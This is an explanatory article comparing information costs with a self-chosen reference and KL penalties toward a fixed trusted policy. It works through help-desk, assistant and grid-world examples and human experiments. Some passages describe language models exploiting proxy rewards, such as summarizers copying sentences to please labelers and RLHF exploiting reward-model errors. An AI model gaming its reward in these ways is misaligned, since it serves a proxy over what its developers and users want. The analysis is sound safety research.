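# Information costs with a self-chosen reference versus KL penalties toward a fixed trusted policy

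## What does it mean to penalize a policy for departing from a reference?

Many models of decision-making describe an agent that maximizes reward minus a penalty for behaving unlike some reference. The reference is a probability distribution over actions, and the penalty grows as the agent's choices move away from it. Economists and psychologists use such models to describe people and animals with limited attention. AI developers use the same mathematics to train language models, and some safety researchers have proposed versions of it to keep a powerful optimizer from behaving too strangely.

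The two families of models differ in where the reference comes from. In one, the reference is the agent's own average behaviour, so it changes when that behaviour changes. In the other, someone chooses the reference beforehand, usually because they trust it, and the agent cannot change it. For any given reference, the best policy has the same formula in both families, so it is easy to assume that conclusions about one apply to the other.

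### States, actions and proxy rewards

A *state* $s$ is the information an agent bases its choice on, and an *action* $a$ is what it then does. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose an automated help desk receives routine and hard questions equally often, so there are two states, each with probability $p(s)=0.5$. The desk can answer a question itself or refer it to a specialist. One policy is to answer 90% of the routine questions and 10% of the hard ones, and refer the rest. The desk then answers half of all questions and refers the other half. The *marginal policy* $m(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ gives these overall frequencies.

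The company also needs a reward $r(s,a)$ for the desk, and it uses customer ratings from 1 to 5. On a hard question, customers give a confident answer a 4 and a referral a 3. Suppose the confident answer is right only a quarter of the time, while the specialists solve nine cases in ten. The company wants problems solved, so the ratings rank the two actions in the wrong order for hard questions. A *proxy reward* is a reward that the agent maximizes but that may differ from what its designers want.

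Something similar happened in an early experiment on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 60,000 human labels to train models to write summaries that labelers would prefer. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred the results to human-written reference summaries in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Copied sentences tend to be accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to check for accuracy, and that the ratings therefore measured something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

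### Two measures of departure

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log-ratio between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in *nats*. Suppose the reference is a cautious human clerk who answers 20% of questions and refers 80%, whatever the question. On routine questions the desk answers 90%, so its divergence from the clerk is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.8)\approx 1.15$ nats. On hard questions the desk answers 10%, and the divergence is 0.04 nats. The average over routine and hard questions is 0.59 nats.

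Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on the order in which the two policies are compared. For routine questions, it is 1.36 nats when measured from the clerk to the desk, instead of 1.15. It is also infinite if the policy ever takes an action that has zero probability under the reference.

*Mutual information* is what comes out when the reference is the marginal policy:

$$I(S;A)=\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,m\big).$$

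Mutual information measures how much the action depends on the state or, equivalently, how much an observer who sees only the action learns about the state. The help desk answers half of all questions, so its mutual information is the divergence of a 90/10 split from a 50/50 split, about 0.37 nats. A desk that answered every routine question and referred every hard one would reach $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats, the maximum for two equally likely states. A desk that answered 90% of routine questions and 90% of hard ones would have zero mutual information.

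### The shared objective and its solution

Both families of models maximize expected reward minus a weight $\lambda$ times the expected divergence:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_s p(s)\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mathrm{ref}\big)\Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the reward that the agent gives up per nat. Economists call this kind of exchange rate a shadow price, and Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, link it to economic models of attention. Notation varies. Ziegler and colleagues write $\lambda$ as $\beta$. Sweeney and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ as $\gamma$, and Gottwald and Braun (2018) write $1/\lambda$ as $\beta$ in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, which studies decision-makers with limited processing capacity.

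As long as the reference is given, nothing connects one state to another, and the problem splits into a separate problem for each state. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, has a short proof of the solution. Define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\mathrm{ref}(a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a}\mathrm{ref}(a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\lambda},$$

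where $Z(s)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi^*(a\mid s)-\lambda\ln\mathrm{ref}(a)+\lambda\ln Z(s)$. Put this in place of the reward in the bracket above, and the reference terms cancel. What remains is

$$\lambda\ln Z(s)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, the divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

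The agent multiplies the reference probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward. For the hard questions at the help desk, with the clerk as reference and $\lambda=1$, the weights are $0.2e^4$ for answering and $0.8e^3$ for referring, so the desk answers 40% of them. That scores 3.30 on the objective. Copying the clerk would score 3.20, and answering every hard question would score only 2.39, because the added penalty exceeds the gain in rating. At the optimum, each action's reward minus its log-ratio penalty is 3.30, so the desk gains nothing by shifting probability from one to the other.

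Only differences in reward matter here. Raising one action's reward by $\lambda$ relative to another's multiplies its odds against that action by $e$, about 2.7. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives a Bayesian reading, in which the reference acts as the prior and the exponential of the reward acts as the evidence.

When $\lambda$ is very large, the exponential factors all approach one and the policy approaches the reference. With $\lambda=10$, the desk answers 22% of hard questions, hardly more than the clerk. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the policy concentrates on the action with the highest reward, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the desk answers 99.98% of hard questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, points out that the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero is the best response *among those the reference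 supports*. If the clerk never promises a refund, the desk never will either, however highly that promise would be rated.

One could also cap the divergence instead of penalizing it. Gottwald and Braun start from an agent that maximizes reward under a cap on the average divergence, then choose the penalty weight $\lambda$ so that the agent meets the cap. For a given reward, the two versions have the same solution, but they respond differently to changes in the reward. Multiplying every rating by ten has the same effect on the penalized version as dividing $\lambda$ by ten, but it doesn't change the solution under a fixed cap. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences under the same penalty weight, so for some experiments they adjusted the weight during training to reach a chosen divergence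 in nats.

### Where the two kinds of reference come from

The self-chosen reference goes back to Claude Shannon. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he asked how much information a channel must carry if the receiver will tolerate some error. His answer was the smallest mutual information between the original and received messages that achieves the required fidelity. The solution already has the exponential form, in which the probability of each possible original, given the received message, falls exponentially with its distance from that message. Shannon found such formal solutions hard to evaluate and apparently of little value, but in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959) he worked out the problem for messages made of discrete letters, using a table of the distortion from reproducing one letter as another. This is *rate-distortion theory*,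 and it underlies lossy compression formats such as JPEG and MP3.

The theory applies to decisions as well as messages if the original message is treated as the state, the reproduction as the action, and the penalty for an error as negative reward. In this form it reached economics as *rational inattention*, which treats attention as scarce, and psychology as *policy compression*, in which a policy that responds to every detail of the situation takes a lot of resources to store or execute. Researchers in this tradition use the reference to measure how much an agent's actions must depend on what it sees, and don't choose it for its good conduct.

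Safety researchers adopted a fixed reference because of a different worry. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a machine told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed that such a machine should choose at random among the top few per cent of actions from a base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. She called this agent a *quantilizer* and proved a limit on its expected cost relative to the base. It uses a cut-off rather than a KL penalty, but the reference serves the same purpose. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the idea to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, without having to check each one.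 It also raises the question of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

Language-model training adopted a fixed reference partly for safety and partly to keep the model competent. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model toward responses that get a high predicted score, called the proxy reward. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty toward the original language model to keep responses varied and to keep the model within the range where the proxy reward is still valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because they asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts most weight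 on the second reason, since training without the penalty can exploit the reward model's errors. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) makes the trust in the reference explicit by defining the general method with a "known (reliable) reference policy".

In RLHF the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the base depends on the prompt, so $\mathrm{ref}(a)$ becomes $b(a\mid s)$. The derivation still holds because each prompt was already a separate problem. But the penalty's meaning changes, because a model that behaves exactly like its base incurs no penalty, however closely the base fits each response to its prompt. Penalizing mutual information would discourage that fit. The divergences are also much larger than in the help-desk example, because the log-ratios add up over all the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in a response. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats when they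 trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone. That is about 0.4 nats for each of 24 tokens, and it makes a typical continuation (in the geometric mean) some 22,000 times more likely under the trained model than under the base.

Real training only approximates the exponential formula. Ziegler and colleagues used a known reward for cheerful text, so they could estimate the best achievable policy by sampling many continuations from the base model and reweighting them. After two million training samples, the trained policy still fell significantly short of this estimate, but further training closed most of the gap.

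### What would count as protection

Because the proxy reward might be wrong, we will use *safety property* to mean a bound on harm or behaviour that holds even if it is. If the company could ensure that its desk answers hard questions at most twice as often as the clerk, the desk would answer at most 40% of them, whatever ratings customers gave. This safety property bounds behaviour, and it also bounds harm if the company knows how much damage an answer to a hard question does on average. The 40% in the worked example for $\lambda=1$ is not a safety property, because it depends on the ratings in that example. If customers had given confident answers a 5 and referrals a 1, the desk would have answered 93% of the hard questions with the same clerk and the same $\lambda$.

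So far, the reference has been given. The desk's original policy, 90% of routine questions and 10% of hard ones, has a penalty of 0.59 nats against the clerk but 0.37 against the desk's own average, and Gottwald and Braun show that no other reference would give that policy a lower penalty. Adopting the average as the reference changes the best policy, which changes the average again. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm repeats these two steps until neither the policy nor the average changes. Apart from the size of the penalty, what changes when the agent may choose the reference?

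## How does an information-limited agent arrive at its own reference?

In information theory, a *channel* is anything, such as a telegraph line, that takes an input and returns an output with some chance of error. A policy is a channel with states as inputs and actions as outputs. In *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) treat a decision-maker as a channel with limited capacity, which has to discard details of the state that have little effect on reward. The help desk that answers 90% of routine questions and 10% of hard ones transmits 0.37 nats per question. With a capacity of 0.2 nats, it could still answer 80% of routine questions and 20% of hard ones, which takes 0.19 nats, but it could hardly separate the two kinds any better.

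*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys a large literature in cognitive science that models people as channels of this kind. Economists usually assume a cost per nat of information instead of a fixed limit. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, imagine someone who learns about the options by asking yes-or-no questions, each at the same cost. The expected number of questions is then proportional to the mutual information between the state and what the person learns.

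In Matějka and McKay's model, the decision-maker first learns something about the state and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that under the best strategy, two different findings never lead to the same action, because telling them apart would add to the information cost without changing what the decision-maker does. The action therefore reveals everything the decision-maker has learned, so the model can leave out perceptions and beliefs and use $\lambda\,I(S;A)$ as the information cost.

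### Why the cheapest reference is the agent's own average

Hold the policy fixed and let $q$ be any reference that does not depend on the state. Subtract the penalty under the marginal policy $m$ from the penalty under $q$:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q\big)-\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,m\big)=\sum_s p(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{m(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The terms in $\ln\pi$ have cancelled. Neither $m(a)$ nor $q(a)$ depends on the state, so averaging over states turns $\pi(a\mid s)$ into $m(a)$, and the right-hand side becomes

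$$\sum_a m(a)\ln\frac{m(a)}{q(a)}=\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,q)\ \ge\ 0.$$

By Gibbs' inequality, this is zero only when $q=m$, so the marginal policy is the unique reference that minimizes the penalty. The help desk's two penalties are 0.59 and 0.37 nats, and the gap between them is the divergence of its 50/50 average from the clerk's 20/80 split.

An agent that chooses its policy and its reference together therefore solves

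$$\max_\pi\ \Big[\sum_s p(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)-\lambda\,I(S;A)\Big].$$

The proof requires the reference to be the same in every state. If it could depend on the whole state, the agent would set it equal to its policy in each state, and the information cost would be zero whatever the agent did. Gottwald and Braun study an intermediate case, where the reference may depend on part of the information, such as which department a question came from. The best reference is then the average policy within each department, and the information cost measures only what the agent's actions reveal about the question beyond its department. They use this to model organizations in which one decision-maker assigns a task and a specialist carries it out.

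Fixed and optimized references developed together in this literature. As Gottwald and Braun recount, Ortega and Braun (2011, 2013) modelled limited rationality as reward maximization under a limit on the divergence from a prior policy. Genewein and Braun (2013) used the term "rate-distortion case" for when the agent also optimizes the prior. Leibfried and Grau-Moya reach the same objective from statistics. If the exponential formula is interpreted as Bayesian, choosing the reference means fitting the prior to make the observed data more probable, a common practice in approximate Bayesian inference. Under that interpretation, even an agent with plenty of capacity has a reason to optimize its reference.

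### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

In general, no formula gives the best policy and the best reference at once, which is why the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm alternates between them. It starts from a reference $q_0$ that gives every action some probability, and each round has two steps:

1. In each state, tilt the reference towards reward: $\pi_{n+1}(a\mid s)=q_n(a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}/Z_n(s)$.
2. Average the resulting policy over states to get a new reference: $q_{n+1}(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,\pi_{n+1}(a\mid s)$.

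Neither step can lower the objective, because the first finds the best policy for the current reference and the second finds the cheapest reference for the current policy. Putting the two steps together shows how the reference itself evolves:

$$q_{n+1}(a)=q_n(a)\sum_s p(s)\,\frac{e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z_n(s)}.$$

An action gains probability when the sum that multiplies $q_n(a)$ is above one and loses it when the sum is below one. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016) show in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* that a reference is optimal exactly when this multiplier is one for every action in use and at most one for every unused action.

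The second condition matters because the exponential formula alone does not guarantee an optimal reference. An action with zero probability in the reference also has zero probability in every state, so it has zero probability in the next reference too. It stays excluded even if including it would be better, so the algorithm can only find the optimum if it starts with every action included.

How fast does the algorithm get there? Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that, over $M$ rounds, the average shortfall from the best attainable value is at most

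$$\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_s p(s)\,\max_a\,\ln\frac{1}{\pi_0(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. They first show that the shortfall in any round is at most $\lambda$ times the expected log-ratio of the new policy to the old one, with the expectation taken under the optimal policy. When these bounds are added up, the intermediate policies cancel and only the first and last remain. For $N$ actions and a uniform start, the bound is $\lambda\ln N/M$. Since the objective never falls, the latest round is at least as good as the average. With two actions and $\lambda=1/3$, a hundred rounds bring the agent within 0.0023 of the best value.

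The bound grows with $\lambda$, and slow convergence can produce misleading results in practice. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that was unsure of the rewards of three actions but expected them to average −1, 0 and 1. At low information costs, it used all three. As $\lambda$ rose, it dropped the worst action and then the middle one, but above $\lambda=10$ it started using all three again, and at the highest values it chose among them almost uniformly. Uniform choice cannot be optimal there, because an agent that gets no information does best by always taking the action with the highest expected reward. The algorithm probably stopped too early. It starts from a uniform policy, and at $\lambda=10{,}000$ a one-point advantage in expected reward raises an action's odds by only about 0.01% per round.

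The value the agent attains is unique, but sometimes more than one policy attains it, although Gottwald and Braun describe the solution as unique. In an example from Matějka and McKay, two actions earn the same reward in every state, so the agent can move probability from one to the other without changing the objective.

### How a rarely needed action disappears

Suppose an automated assistant receives instructions. Nine in ten are clear, and the assistant should proceed. One in ten is ambiguous, and the assistant should stop and ask. It earns 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one.

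With $\lambda=0.5$ and a fixed base that is uniform over the two actions, the right action gets a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.39$ and the wrong one a factor of 1. The assistant therefore asks in about 88% of ambiguous cases and, unnecessarily, in about 12% of clear ones. Overall, it asks 19.5% of the time.

With an optimized reference, this is only the first round. The second round starts from a reference under which the assistant asks 19.5% of the time, and averaging the new policy lowers this to 9.3%. Further rounds give 5.5% and 3.7%, and eventually each round cuts the rate by about 14%. The rate converges to zero, so in the limit the assistant never asks, even when the instruction is ambiguous.

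The exact threshold follows from the condition on the multipliers. Write $g=e^{1/\lambda}$, let $q$ be the probability of asking under the reference, and let $Z_1=(1-q)g+q$ and $Z_2=qg+(1-q)$ be the normalizing sums for clear and ambiguous instructions. If the assistant uses both actions, both multipliers equal one:

$$\frac{0.9\,g}{Z_1}+\frac{0.1}{Z_2}=1,\qquad \frac{0.9}{Z_1}+\frac{0.1\,g}{Z_2}=1.$$

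Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $Z_1=9Z_2$, and solving for $q$ gives

$$q=\frac{g-9}{10\,(g-1)}.$$

This is positive only if $g>9$, which means $\lambda<1/\ln 9\approx 0.455$. At $\lambda=1/3$, $g$ is about 20.1, and the assistant asks 5.8% of the time overall and 55% of the time when the instruction is ambiguous.

| Penalty weight | Reference | Asks when clear | Asks when ambiguous | Asks overall | Right action |
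|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fixed, uniform | 11.9% | 88.1% | 19.5% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | Optimized | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 1/3 | Fixed, uniform | 4.7% | 95.3% | 13.8% | 95.3% |
| 1/3 | Optimized | 0.3% | 55.3% | 5.8% | 95.3% |

At $\lambda=1/3$, the two assistants take the right action equally often but make different mistakes. With the uniform base, about 43 instructions in a thousand lead to a needless question and 5 to a missed one. With the optimized reference, about 3 lead to a needless question and 45 to a missed one. The reward counts both mistakes the same, so the two assistants earn the same average reward, but the difference might matter a lot to someone affected by a missed question.

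The threshold has an intuitive explanation. Caplin and colleagues show that in problems of this kind, an optimal agent gathers just enough information for each action it uses to be right equally often. Here that frequency is $g/(1+g)$, which is 95% at $\lambda=1/3$ and 88% at $\lambda=0.5$. But an assistant that always proceeds is already right 90% of the time without reading the instruction carefully, so at $\lambda=0.5$ it has no reason to read more carefully. If ambiguous instructions are rarer, $\lambda$ has to be lower before the assistant will ever ask. The threshold falls to about 0.22 when one instruction in a hundred is ambiguous and to 0.14 when one in a thousand is.

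Dropping the question is the right choice under the assistant's own objective, because always proceeding earns 0.90 with no penalty, while the policy with the uniform base earns 0.88 even before its penalty. This becomes a problem if the proxy reward understates the value of a question. At $\lambda=0.5$, raising the reward for asking about an ambiguous instruction from 1 to 1.1 would be enough to make the assistant ask again. But if a question is really worth 10 and the proxy reward for it is 1, the assistant still never asks.

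A fixed base cannot remove an action in this way. If the base gives asking a nonzero probability, the exponential formula keeps the assistant's probability of asking above zero for any finite rewards and any positive $\lambda$. That probability may still be small. With a base that asks 1% of the time and $\lambda=0.5$, the assistant would ask about only 7% of ambiguous instructions.

### Options that nobody considers

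Marketing researchers have long observed that shoppers choose from a small part of what is on sale, which they call the *consideration set*. Most economic models take this set as given and describe what happens next. One possible explanation of where the set comes from is that the agent chooses it when deciding what information is worth having.

Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive person chooses according to the exponential formula, with the person's own overall choice frequencies as the reference. An option with an overall frequency of zero therefore has zero probability in every state, even where it is best. In their example, a commuter can take a train, which is worth 0.5 for certain, or one of two buses, each equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). If the buses' speeds are negatively correlated, one of them is probably fast, and the commuter does better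 by working out which one than by checking whether both are slow. With $\lambda=0.4$ and a correlation of −0.4, the condition on the multipliers implies that the commuter never takes the train, even though it is the best choice on the 15% of days when both buses are slow.

A consideration set can leave out options that together have a large chance of including the best one. Caplin and colleagues consider a shopper who knows that one of ten products is good and worth 1, while the rest are worth nothing. Each product is 0.8 times as likely to be the good one as the product before it, and $\lambda=1$. The shopper considers only the first three products. There is a 45% chance that the good product is among the other seven, but the shopper never buys any of them and learns nothing about them. The shopper buys the first product 54% of the time, although its prior chance of being good was only 22%.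 Each of the three is good about 31% of the time when the shopper buys it.

In the ten-product example, options drop out one after another as the information cost $\lambda$ rises, but in other problems an option that has dropped out can return. In one such problem, a shopper can choose a safe option worth 5.5 or one of five risky options, each equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. At $\lambda=1$, the shopper takes the safe option only on the rare occasions when all five risky ones look bad. At $\lambda=2$, identifying those occasions is no longer worthwhile, and the shopper never takes the safe option. At $\lambda=20$, the shopper takes it again, but with hardly any investigation, and at $\lambda=30$ the shopper takes nothing else. How often an agent takes a safe action is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognizes when that action is needed.

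The agent's base also depends on which other actions are available. Matějka and McKay describe someone who always takes a safe option because one state is very likely and learning more isn't worth the information cost. They then add a bet that pays a large amount in the likely state and loses the same amount in the unlikely one. This makes it worthwhile to find out which state holds, and the person then sometimes takes a third option that was available all along but that they had never chosen. With a fixed base, adding an action could not change the odds between two existing actions in a given state, because those odds depend only on the two actions' rewards and base probabilities.

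In most models of consideration sets, people overlook options, but Matějka and McKay's decision-maker knows about every option and excludes some based on how likely each is to be the best. This selection is optimal only if the agent has the right probabilities for the states and the right rewards for each option. If the assistant settles on a reference that gives asking for clarification zero probability, and ambiguous instructions then become more common, it can't adapt until it recomputes the reference, starting from one that includes asking.

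### When actions change future states

In all these examples, the choice doesn't affect which states come up later. A robot or a game-playing program, however, acts many times in a row, and each action affects which states come next. The standard tool for such problems is a *value function* $V(s)$, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. One way to compute it is value iteration, which starts from a guess and repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

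With a fixed base, adding the penalty changes little. In the exponential formula, the immediate reward gives way to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \mathrm{ref}(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big]\Big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The agent can still update one state at a time.

An optimized reference is the agent's average behaviour across all states, so the penalty for an action in one state depends on how often the agent takes that action in the others. If the assistant starts asking about ambiguous instructions more often, the penalty for asking also falls when an instruction is clear. Leibfried and Grau-Moya point out that the update therefore cannot treat each state separately, and that the usual proofs that value iteration converges to a single answer do not carry over directly.

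The other complication is that the marginal policy, which serves as the reference, averages over states according to how often they occur, and those frequencies now depend on the agent's policy. For example, an assistant that asks good questions early in a job may meet fewer ambiguous instructions later. Tishby and Polani (2011), who had proposed the optimized reference for sequential problems, avoided this by using a state distribution that did not depend on the policy. Leibfried and Grau-Moya do the same in their theoretical analysis, and leave open how to make that distribution consistent with the states the agent actually visits.

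Their method has two loops. The inner loop holds the value function fixed and runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, with future values included in the reward, until the policy and the reference converge. The outer loop then updates the value function and runs the inner loop again. The convergence result covers only the inner loop. Their paper's only evidence that the outer loop converges is that it did so in small grid worlds, both in their own tests and in Tishby and Polani's.

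In larger problems, such as controlling a simulated robot, a policy-independent distribution over states would include body positions that the robot could never reach. For such robots, Leibfried and Grau-Moya instead train a separate neural network to approximate the marginal policy, using actions stored from the agent's past experience. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues find several such variants in the literature, some with a fixed state distribution and others with the one that the policy produces. None of these matches rate-distortion theory exactly, because Shannon's theory assumes a fixed source and a fixed table of how bad each error is. In a sequential problem, how bad an error is depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so the table changes with the policy. According to Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, variants of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm nevertheless tend to converge in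 practice, and the resulting policies approach the reward-maximizing one as capacity grows.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya's grid world shows how differently an agent can behave under the two references when information is heavily penalized. The agent moves around a 16-by-16 grid towards a goal in the bottom left corner. It earns 9 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and it can move in four directions or stay put. At a very high $\lambda$, the agent wanders at random if its reference is fixed and uniform, but adopts the best policy that ignores its position if the reference is optimized. On an open grid, that policy would move only left and down.

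## Do people, animals and learning algorithms behave this way?

People and animals tend to repeat earlier choices whether or not those choices earned a reward, much as the grid-world agent with an optimized reference moves left and down wherever it is. Psychologists call this *perseveration*. Gershman (2020) argued in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity* that perseveration comes from balancing reward against the mutual information between states and actions.

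An agent's mistakes can reveal which kind of reference it has. Suppose a person sees one of three images and has to press the matching key. The first image appears 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. A correct press earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\lambda=0.5$. When the second image appears, the two wrong keys earn the same, so their relative odds depend only on how likely each is under the reference. With a uniform reference, the person presses each wrong key 11% of the time. With an optimized reference, the person presses the first image's key 39% of the time and the third image's key 7%. Overall accuracy is 79% in both cases, so we couldn't tell the two references apart from overall accuracy alone.

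### The reward-complexity frontier

Psychologists call the mutual information $I(S;A)$ *policy complexity*. The *reward-complexity frontier* is the highest average reward that any policy can earn at each level of policy complexity. For the assistant that can proceed or ask a question, the frontier starts at a reward of 0.90 with zero nats, where the assistant always proceeds, and reaches 1.00 at 0.33 nats. At $\lambda=1/3$, the assistant is right equally often with either reference, but it uses 0.13 nats with the optimized reference, which puts it on the frontier, and 0.21 nats with the uniform base, which puts it below. The slope of the frontier at each point equals $\lambda$ and falls as complexity grows, so each further nat adds less reward.

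To place a person on this graph, researchers count how often the person gave each response to each stimulus and estimate the mutual information from the counts. Calculating it directly from the observed frequencies gives too high a figure, because some responses will coincide with some stimuli by chance. Someone who pressed three keys at random for 90 trials would appear to have a policy complexity of about 0.02 nats. Researchers often use a correction that Hutter published in 2002, which averages the mutual information over every table of probabilities that could have produced the counts, weighting each table by how plausible it is. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, treated tables with many near-zero entries as more plausible from the start, because each stimulus in their data had only one correct response.

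### Which wrong key do people press?

The first study designed to test these predictions was Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. Earlier work had reanalysed data from other experiments. They recruited 200 people online, who learned from feedback which of three keys to press for each of three images. There were three tasks, each with a control condition and one change:

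- In the first task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others, as in the example above.
- In the second, one key was correct for all three images, although two of the images also had a second correct key.
- In the third, two of the images shared a correct key, and participants had one second to respond instead of two.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations across participants. For the first two tasks, the last column compares the frequent key with another key that was equally good for the image on screen. For the third, it gives how much more often people wrongly pressed the frequent key when they had less time.

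| Change | Policy complexity | Average reward | Bias towards the frequent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image more common | No clear change | +0.34 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| One key correct for every image | −0.20 | +0.89 | 0.31 to 0.34 |
| Less time to respond | −0.50 | −0.49 | 0.32 |

The biases are small, but they appear where an optimized reference predicts them. In the first two tasks, people showed no bias in the control condition, where each key was correct equally often. In the third, time pressure did not make people press the infrequent wrong key more often. Lai and Gershman also randomized which key went with which image, so a preference for a particular key could not explain the results.

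Among participants with low policy complexity, those with a stronger bias gained more reward when one image became more common (a correlation of 0.32) or when one key became correct for every image (0.79). Lai and Gershman found no such relationship among participants with high policy complexity. This makes sense if perseveration is a good use of limited capacity, since someone who can distinguish all three images has little need for a default.

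They compared five versions of policy compression with two other kinds of model. One was a standard reinforcement-learning model, which learns the value of each key for each image and then applies the exponential formula with a uniform reference. The other added a working memory that stores recent outcomes perfectly but forgets them quickly. Neither kind predicts a preference between two equally rewarded keys. The compression models also generally fitted people's choices and response times better according to the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better.

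The size of the rivals' loss is harder to judge. Lai and Gershman report an average BIC gap of 7,863, but this comes from data they simulated with their preferred compression model. It shows that their method can tell the two classes of model apart, but does not measure how much better one class describes people. The compression models and their rivals also used different equations for response times, so a difference in overall fit may not come from the reference. The pattern of key presses is better evidence, but a habit of repeating frequent key presses might also produce it, and neither rival included such a habit. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that motor habits and other kinds of perseveration may play a part. They also found that most participants fell short of the frontier, and their analysis could not reliably tell the five compression models apart.

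### A larger set of actions

With only three keys, people can easily keep every option in mind. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (Liu and Gershman, 2025) used six images and seven keys. Six of the keys each earned 1 point for one image and lost 0.18 for each of the other five. The seventh, called the safety key, earned 0.2 for every image. Someone who ignored the images would earn 0.2 per press with the safety key and about 0.02 on average with any other. As capacity shrinks, an optimized reference should therefore concentrate on the safety key, while a uniform reference would make presses increasingly random.

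Liu and Gershman told participants the correct keys beforehand and gave them 2 seconds, 1 second or half a second to respond. They excluded 26 of the 101 recruits for missing the deadline at least 20 times, which may have removed some of the people who found the time pressure hardest. As predicted, the remaining 75 had lower policy complexity, earned less and pressed the safety key more when they had less time. Responses took about 0.27 seconds longer for each additional bit (0.69 nats) of policy complexity.

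People also used fewer different keys when they had less time. In the model of Caplin and colleagues, the information cost alone determines which options drop out. Liu and Gershman instead assume a separate limit on how many actions a person can consider. The person selects a few actions, then finds the best policy among them. At zero complexity, this limit causes no loss as long as the selected actions include the safety key, but the loss grows as the person responds more precisely to the images. Participants who used more keys also had more complex policies (a correlation of 0.67). Part of this correlation is automatic, because someone who uses only $N$ keys cannot have a policy complexity above $\ln N$ nats.

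Liu and Gershman simulated a task with 16 states and 32 actions to find out which actions are worth considering. Selecting actions in proportion to their average reward across states worked better than selecting them at random, particularly when the agent considered few actions and had low policy complexity. The advantage disappeared when the simulated agent corrected for having oversampled the generally good actions. The correction brings the policy closer to the one that would be best with all 32 actions, but with a small sample it can reduce reward overall.

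Thirteen participants did not fit the theory well. They used six or seven keys but had low policy complexity, and earned less than they would have by always pressing the safety key. Liu and Gershman suspect that these people misremembered which keys earned what, and their simulations with noisy rewards produced similar losses. The theory, by contrast, assumes that the agent knows the rewards and only has trouble using that knowledge.

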